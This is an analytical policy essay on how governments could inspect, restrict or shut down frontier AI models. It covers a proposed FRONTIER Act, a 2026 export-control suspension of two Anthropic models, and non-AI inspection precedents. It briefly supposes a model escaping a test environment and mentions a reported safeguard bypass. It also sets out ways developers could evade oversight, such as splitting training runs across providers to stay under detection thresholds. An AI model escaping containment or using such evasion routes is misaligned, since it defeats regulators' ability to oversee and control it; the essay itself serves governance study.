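An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, which requires a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, would threaten a developer much more than a fine for denying access. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination before completing that finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent.

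Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by April 10 and has the burden of showing that the evidence supports the order. The provisional order lapses on April 15, after 45 days, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the current facts.

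The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but it generally couldn't challenge a provisional order there until a final one had followed. A company's main product could therefore be off the market for up to 45 days with no court review except of constitutional claims. That is a long time for a business that earns most of its money from its newest model, but a shorter limit might expire before officials understood the problem.

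Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for 10 years. By default, the order would also cover new models trained largely on the original model's outputs and modified versions of the model, such as a fine-tuned version released under a new name.

To issue such an order, the Secretary would need grounds to think that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer's refusal of an inspection would not be enough. The evidence of that risk might be in the files the developer was withholding. The bill partly addresses this problem by letting an order depend on whether particular safeguards exist. If outside evidence showed that a model had escaped from one test environment, the Secretary might suspend similar tests until the developer demonstrated that the other environments were sealed.

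Another bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would require covered companies to maintain a technical means of shutting down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Any law on emergency orders should include the requirement to maintain a means of shutdown, because an order to stop a model is of little use if its developer can't stop it.

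### Export controls in place of an inspection law

In June 2026 the government had no inspection or emergency-order powers written for AI. When officials became worried about Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, they used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required the company to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

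The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The evidence for this risk concerned a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials had described this evidence only verbally. It had watched a demonstration in which the method found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no technical finding that would let anyone check Anthropic's account.

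Anthropic had not refused to cooperate either. It says it worked with the government and outside testers for weeks before the launch to look for weaknesses in the safeguards. Inspectors with a clear mandate could have tried the reported method on Fable and its competitors, compared the results and asked Anthropic for logs showing whether anyone had used the method. That might have taken several days. The government could then have chosen a narrower remedy, such as blocking one kind of request.

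The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

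Representative Sam Liccardo also asked for an explanation. His office's June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), called the action a significant new use of export controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models. Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He said officials had spent the previous two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The shutdown therefore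 gave the government a great deal of influence over the safeguards, without any published standard for them.

Export law includes powers to demand records and testimony. If courts accept that a model is a controlled item, officials could use those powers to get information from its developer. Their questions would still have to concern exports, so the powers would be much better suited to investigating who could use a model than whether the developer had tested it honestly.

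Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair, transparent process set out in statute. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June letter, because the Commerce Department could have said it was acting to keep the models from foreign military intelligence. A judge would then have had to decide whether fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

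## When inspectors were refused or the evidence was abroad

No AI developer is known to have turned away an inspector with a legal right to enter, so the best evidence about refusals comes from other fields. In several of those refusals, the regulator also faced the problem that the records were in another country.

### Sixteen days at Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, was investigating Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of misusing data from millions of Facebook accounts. On March 7 the ICO demanded access to the firm's premises. The ICO later said the firm had not responded by the deadline, according to Legal IT Insider's *ICO seeks warrant to access Cambridge Analytica systems* (2018). But according to a High Court judgment described in A&O Shearman's *English judgment shines light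 on ICO investigation into Cambridge Analytica*, the firm offered some of the information and the ICO thought it too little.

On March 19 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, announced on television that she would seek a warrant. Consultants hired by Facebook had meanwhile begun their own search of the firm's premises but stopped at the ICO's request. The High Court granted the warrant on March 23, after a 24-hour delay reported by DW. The Washington Times (2018) reported that roughly 20 officials went in at 8 p.m. that day and left at about 3 a.m.

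The firm therefore had 16 days' notice that the regulator wanted to come in, and four days' notice of the warrant. That gave staff plenty of time to destroy evidence, whether or not anyone did. In 2020 the ICO reported finding evidence that the firm had drawn up plans to move its data offshore to avoid scrutiny.

Much of the delay came from the law. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, the ICO normally had to give seven days' written notice, be unreasonably refused access, and then let the occupier contest the warrant before a judge. The judge could waive these steps if the case was urgent or if notice would defeat the purpose of the search, but the second ground was hard to argue once the ICO had announced its plan on the evening news.

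Denham had asked Parliament for stronger powers, as Simmons & Simmons' *Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and the ICO* noted at the time. The Data Protection Act 2018, which took effect that May, let the ICO inspect private companies without their consent, and without the usual seven days' notice in urgent cases. The Act also let courts order companies to hand over information, and made it a crime to destroy or hide material that the ICO had demanded. The maximum fine rose from £500,000 to 4 percent of worldwide turnover or about £17.5 million, whichever is higher. Parliament did not legislate for compulsory interviews until 2025. Warrants still normally require seven days' notice, with much the same exceptions as before.

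The firm's resistance was at least partly justified. Investors later sued its chief executive, Alexander Nix, for handling the ICO badly, but the judge rejected the claim and found that there was "good reason to resist a wide ranging search with no clear limits." An AI authority that expects a refusal would do better to go to a judge with a list of the servers it wants to examine before it goes on television.

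### North Korea's two closed sites

A government can refuse inspectors more firmly than a company can, because no local court will order it to let them in. North Korea refused inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1993. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and had let inspectors in from 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium at least three times, and American satellite images showed two undeclared sites that looked like stores for the resulting waste.

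Routine inspections couldn't settle the matter because they cover only the places a country has declared. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of the two sites, a rarely used power for cases where a country's own information isn't enough. North Korea said the sites were military and refused. The table compares the agency's types of access with the "challenge" inspection that a later treaty created for chemical weapons.

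| Type of access | What starts it | Where inspectors may go | Usual notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA routine inspection | The schedule | Agreed points at declared sites | About a day to a week; some visits unannounced |
| IAEA special inspection | The country's information is inadequate | Additional places, after consulting the country | No fixed period |
| IAEA complementary access | A question about a site or a declaration | Other parts of nuclear sites, and some places beyond them | 24 hours, or as little as two if inspectors are already on site |
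| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | A request from another member country | Any place in the accused country | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country |

The agency had few options after the refusal. Its board gave North Korea a month to comply, and North Korea responded on March 12 by announcing that it would leave the treaty. On April 1 the board found North Korea in breach and referred the case to the United Nations Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. In June, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

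In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing how the reactor had run in earlier years. A deal with the United States that October froze the reactor but put off inspection of the two sites for years. The IAEA never carried out its special inspection, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The inspectors had found the discrepancy within months, but nobody had agreed beforehand what would happen if a country refused. The response therefore depended on bargaining among governments that had other worries, including war. This episode and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program led to the complementary access in the table, which dates from 1997 and applies only to countries that accept an additional agreement. North Korea never brought one into force.

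### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, looks much tougher on paper. Any member country can demand an inspection of any place in another, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The treaty organization's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The accused country may protect secrets through "managed access". It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter, for example by letting them pick a few at random. If it keeps them out of a room, it has to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation there.

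No country is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost 30 years. One reason is that if inspectors find nothing, the accuser has damaged a diplomatic relationship and perhaps revealed what its spies knew, and it may face a retaliatory request. Governments also have less confrontational options, such as asking for clarification or, after a chemical attack, requesting an investigation of it. The United States weakened the principle of challenge inspections with a 1998 law that lets its president refuse one on national security grounds.

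The power may still have deterred some violations, but we can't tell from the fact that it was never used. Officials who have never used a power tend to find its first use alarming. An AI authority could avoid this by routinely visiting every developer at short notice, so that a visit doesn't amount to an accusation. It also shouldn't leave the decision to inspect to competitors, who would have similar fears to rival governments.

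### Twenty-one mailboxes in China

Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, has given European courts a chance to decide whether officials can demand company records kept abroad. In April 2024 the European Commission inspected Nuctech's subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands to see whether foreign state subsidies were distorting competition. When officials asked for employees' email, the subsidiaries replied that some Chinese employees' mailboxes were on their parent company's servers in China. The Commission told them to preserve the mailboxes and hand over the contents.

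The subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspection decision and the demands. Its president refused in August 2024, reasoning in *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024) that the Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU whose conduct may have substantial effects inside it. Otherwise, European companies would have an incentive to store their data elsewhere. The subsidiaries also hadn't explained why they couldn't open the mailboxes from laptops connected to the Chinese servers. The president tested the Commission's decision only against EU law, not Chinese secrecy law.

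The Nuctech order decided only that the companies had not made a good enough case for suspension, and it left the main dispute open. Nuctech lost an appeal in March 2025, mainly because it hadn't shown that complying would cause serious and irreparable harm. Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026) goes too far in treating the order as a settled rule that the Commission may demand whatever a European office can technically open.

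At the main hearing on April 14, 2026, the judges considered whether 21 archived mailboxes in China were "accessible" to the subsidiaries under the subsidies law, according to *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) by VBB, which represents Nuctech. A month later, China's justice ministry ordered all organizations and individuals not to help with the EU's cross-border demands in the case. The court had not ruled by mid-June, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026). The firm expects the ruling to affect other fields, possibly including AI law.

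If an engineer in an American developer's Dublin office can open its training logs from a laptop, the developer would struggle, on the reasoning of the 2024 order, to argue that keeping the logs on a server in Texas puts them beyond the reach of EU officials. Those officials can't enter premises to investigate a general-purpose model, but they can demand information from its developer. If the developer cut off the Dublin office's access after a request arrived, the access records would show when. If it had kept European staff away from the logs from the start, perhaps for security reasons, the argument based on access from Dublin would fail, and officials would have to rely on their power over the parent company.

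Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) contrasts the EU court's order with British decisions. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office couldn't use its document powers to make an American company that did no business in Britain produce papers kept abroad. In the United States, a 1987 Supreme Court decision allows judges who have weighed both countries' interests to demand documents even when a foreign law forbids their disclosure.

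Regulators can respond to a refusal with fines. Under the subsidies law, these can reach 1 percent of yearly turnover, with a further penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies*. Regulators can also draw an unfavorable conclusion from the missing evidence. Geopolitechs describes a case in which Chinese banks withheld their loan records, so the Commission calculated the subsidy using interest rates paid by lower-rated companies in Taiwan.

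That method would need changes for AI. Officials can estimate a fair interest rate from other loans, but they can't use another developer's model to estimate what a missing test log would have shown. A law could instead require the developer to prove that it ran the test, and treat the test as not done if the developer doesn't provide the log. The developer would then lose permission to sell the model, or have to repeat the test in front of officials, even if its home government had forbidden it to release the log.

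### What a regulator can reach at home

When a developer's staff, model weights and training servers are all in another country, a regulator has to rely on whatever the developer keeps or does in the regulator's own territory.

| Within reach | What it offers | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Local representative | Someone to receive demands and answer for the company | What happened in training, unless the company sends the records |
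| Local office | Staff, laptops and any systems they can open | Anything the company keeps from that office |
| Data center serving local customers | Which model those customers are using | How the developer tested it; what runs elsewhere |
| Cloud provider | Usage logs and bills that the developer can't edit | What a model learned; computing on the developer's own chips |
| Access to the market | A strong reason to cooperate | Models that people can get without the developer |

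Cloud records are probably the most useful evidence on this list. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates them as usable now because providers already record chip type, hours used and power drawn. Software that analyzes such signals has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in research, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

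A developer could also split the work. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁷

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take roughly 32,000 chips running for 90 days, which no provider would overlook. If the developer split the run evenly over four providers in four countries, each provider would see only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the threshold. The countries' regulators would have to pool their figures to detect the full run. Splitting a run this way slows it down, so a developer would need a good reason to do it.

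Blocking sales puts more pressure on the developer than any other measure, but it works only if the developer wants the customers. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe has a lot to lose by refusing the Commission. A sales ban there may not hurt a developer that has published its weights for anyone to download, and local users can keep running the copies they have.

### South Korea's right of entry

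South Korea's AI Basic Act seems to let officials enter an AI company's offices, which would go further than the EU has. The act took effect on January 22, 2026, and covers activity abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. Article 40 lets the science ministry demand materials or investigate when it suspects a breach of certain duties or receives a complaint. A parliamentary subcommittee added the provision in a single day. Asia Economy reported that the provision allowed officials to enter a company's premises and examine its ledgers and documents.

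Those words suit an accounting inspection better than an inspection of an AI developer. Officials could reasonably argue that a test log is a document, but they would have more trouble claiming a right to run the model or log in to a server in another country.

The fines are also small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000). Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and ignoring an order to stop or correct a violation. Refusing to let officials in isn't on the list. A company that refused would apparently risk a fine only if the ministry found a violation some other way, ordered a correction and was ignored.

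The rules on representatives apply to foreign companies that had worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of a million daily users in Korea, according to the International Trade Administration. For a company with 1 trillion won in annual revenue, the maximum fine is 0.003 percent of that revenue. Asia Economy reported that a draft of the detailed rules allowed the representative to be a Korean law firm. Officials who searched the firm's office would find correspondence and perhaps copies of material the developer had chosen to send.

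There is no public record of the ministry using Article 40 against a developer. It has promised to hold off on most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases such as deaths, human rights violations or national damage, as Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* explains. The act's safety duties apply only to models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's basic rights. The ministry has already begun reviewing the act, so its powers may change before it uses them.

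### Inspecting AI under a treaty

National laws can do little when a government backs a company's refusal to be inspected, as China did with Nuctech, so some researchers propose international inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ways to detect secret training runs and secret data centers. It suggests sending inspectors to data centers, chip factories and developers to interview staff, audit documents and training records, and possibly review code.

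Those visits need the host country's consent, so Wasil and colleagues also propose methods that don't need it. Satellite images can show a large data center's heat and cooling equipment, much as they showed the suspected waste sites in North Korea. Customs records can reveal large imports of chips, and power use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site does. A government could hide a data center underground or beside a power station, or pump its heat into a lake, but hiding it from all these methods at once would be harder. Wasil and colleagues also propose regular face-to-face interviews with employees, since a state that wants to cheat may stop employees from contacting inspectors.

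The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectors have a great advantage because they deal with physical material. Plutonium that inspectors have weighed and sealed in one building isn't also in another. An inspector who finds an AI model's weights in one building still doesn't know how many other copies exist. A 2-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and the original looks the same afterwards.

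Software also leaves less evidence behind than nuclear or chemical work does. Tiny traces of plutonium showed what North Korea's scientists had done and exposed the country's declaration as false. Chemical weapons inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after arriving in a country before they get inside the site. That delay is tolerable because production equipment is bulky, chemical residues can persist, and within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival the host country has to start recording vehicles that leave the site. At a data center, evidence would mainly leave through the network cable, so inspectors would need to monitor it from the moment they gave notice. An operator could still destroy evidence by erasing a drive on site.

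This is why most proposals concentrate on chips. Chips can't be sent over the internet, and a developer needs a great many to train a frontier model or run it for millions of people. But a thief needs only a few servers to run one stolen copy, and as training methods improve, someone may be able to train a dangerous model at a site too small for the treaty to cover.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital, hard to detect, useful throughout the economy and mostly in the hands of private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful where it fails, because it shows which nuclear methods not to copy. According to one of the reviewed works, the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other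 and saw a benefit in doing so. The United States and China have reached no such understanding about AI.

The technology for checking chips isn't ready either. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as chips that securely count their own operations, are among the least developed. Ansari cites estimates that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If chipmakers started in January 2027, a treaty could rely on the chips sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari would settle for chips that reveal tampering rather than prevent it. The IAEA uses seals in a similar way. They can't stop anyone from taking plutonium, but inspectors who find a broken one know where to look next.
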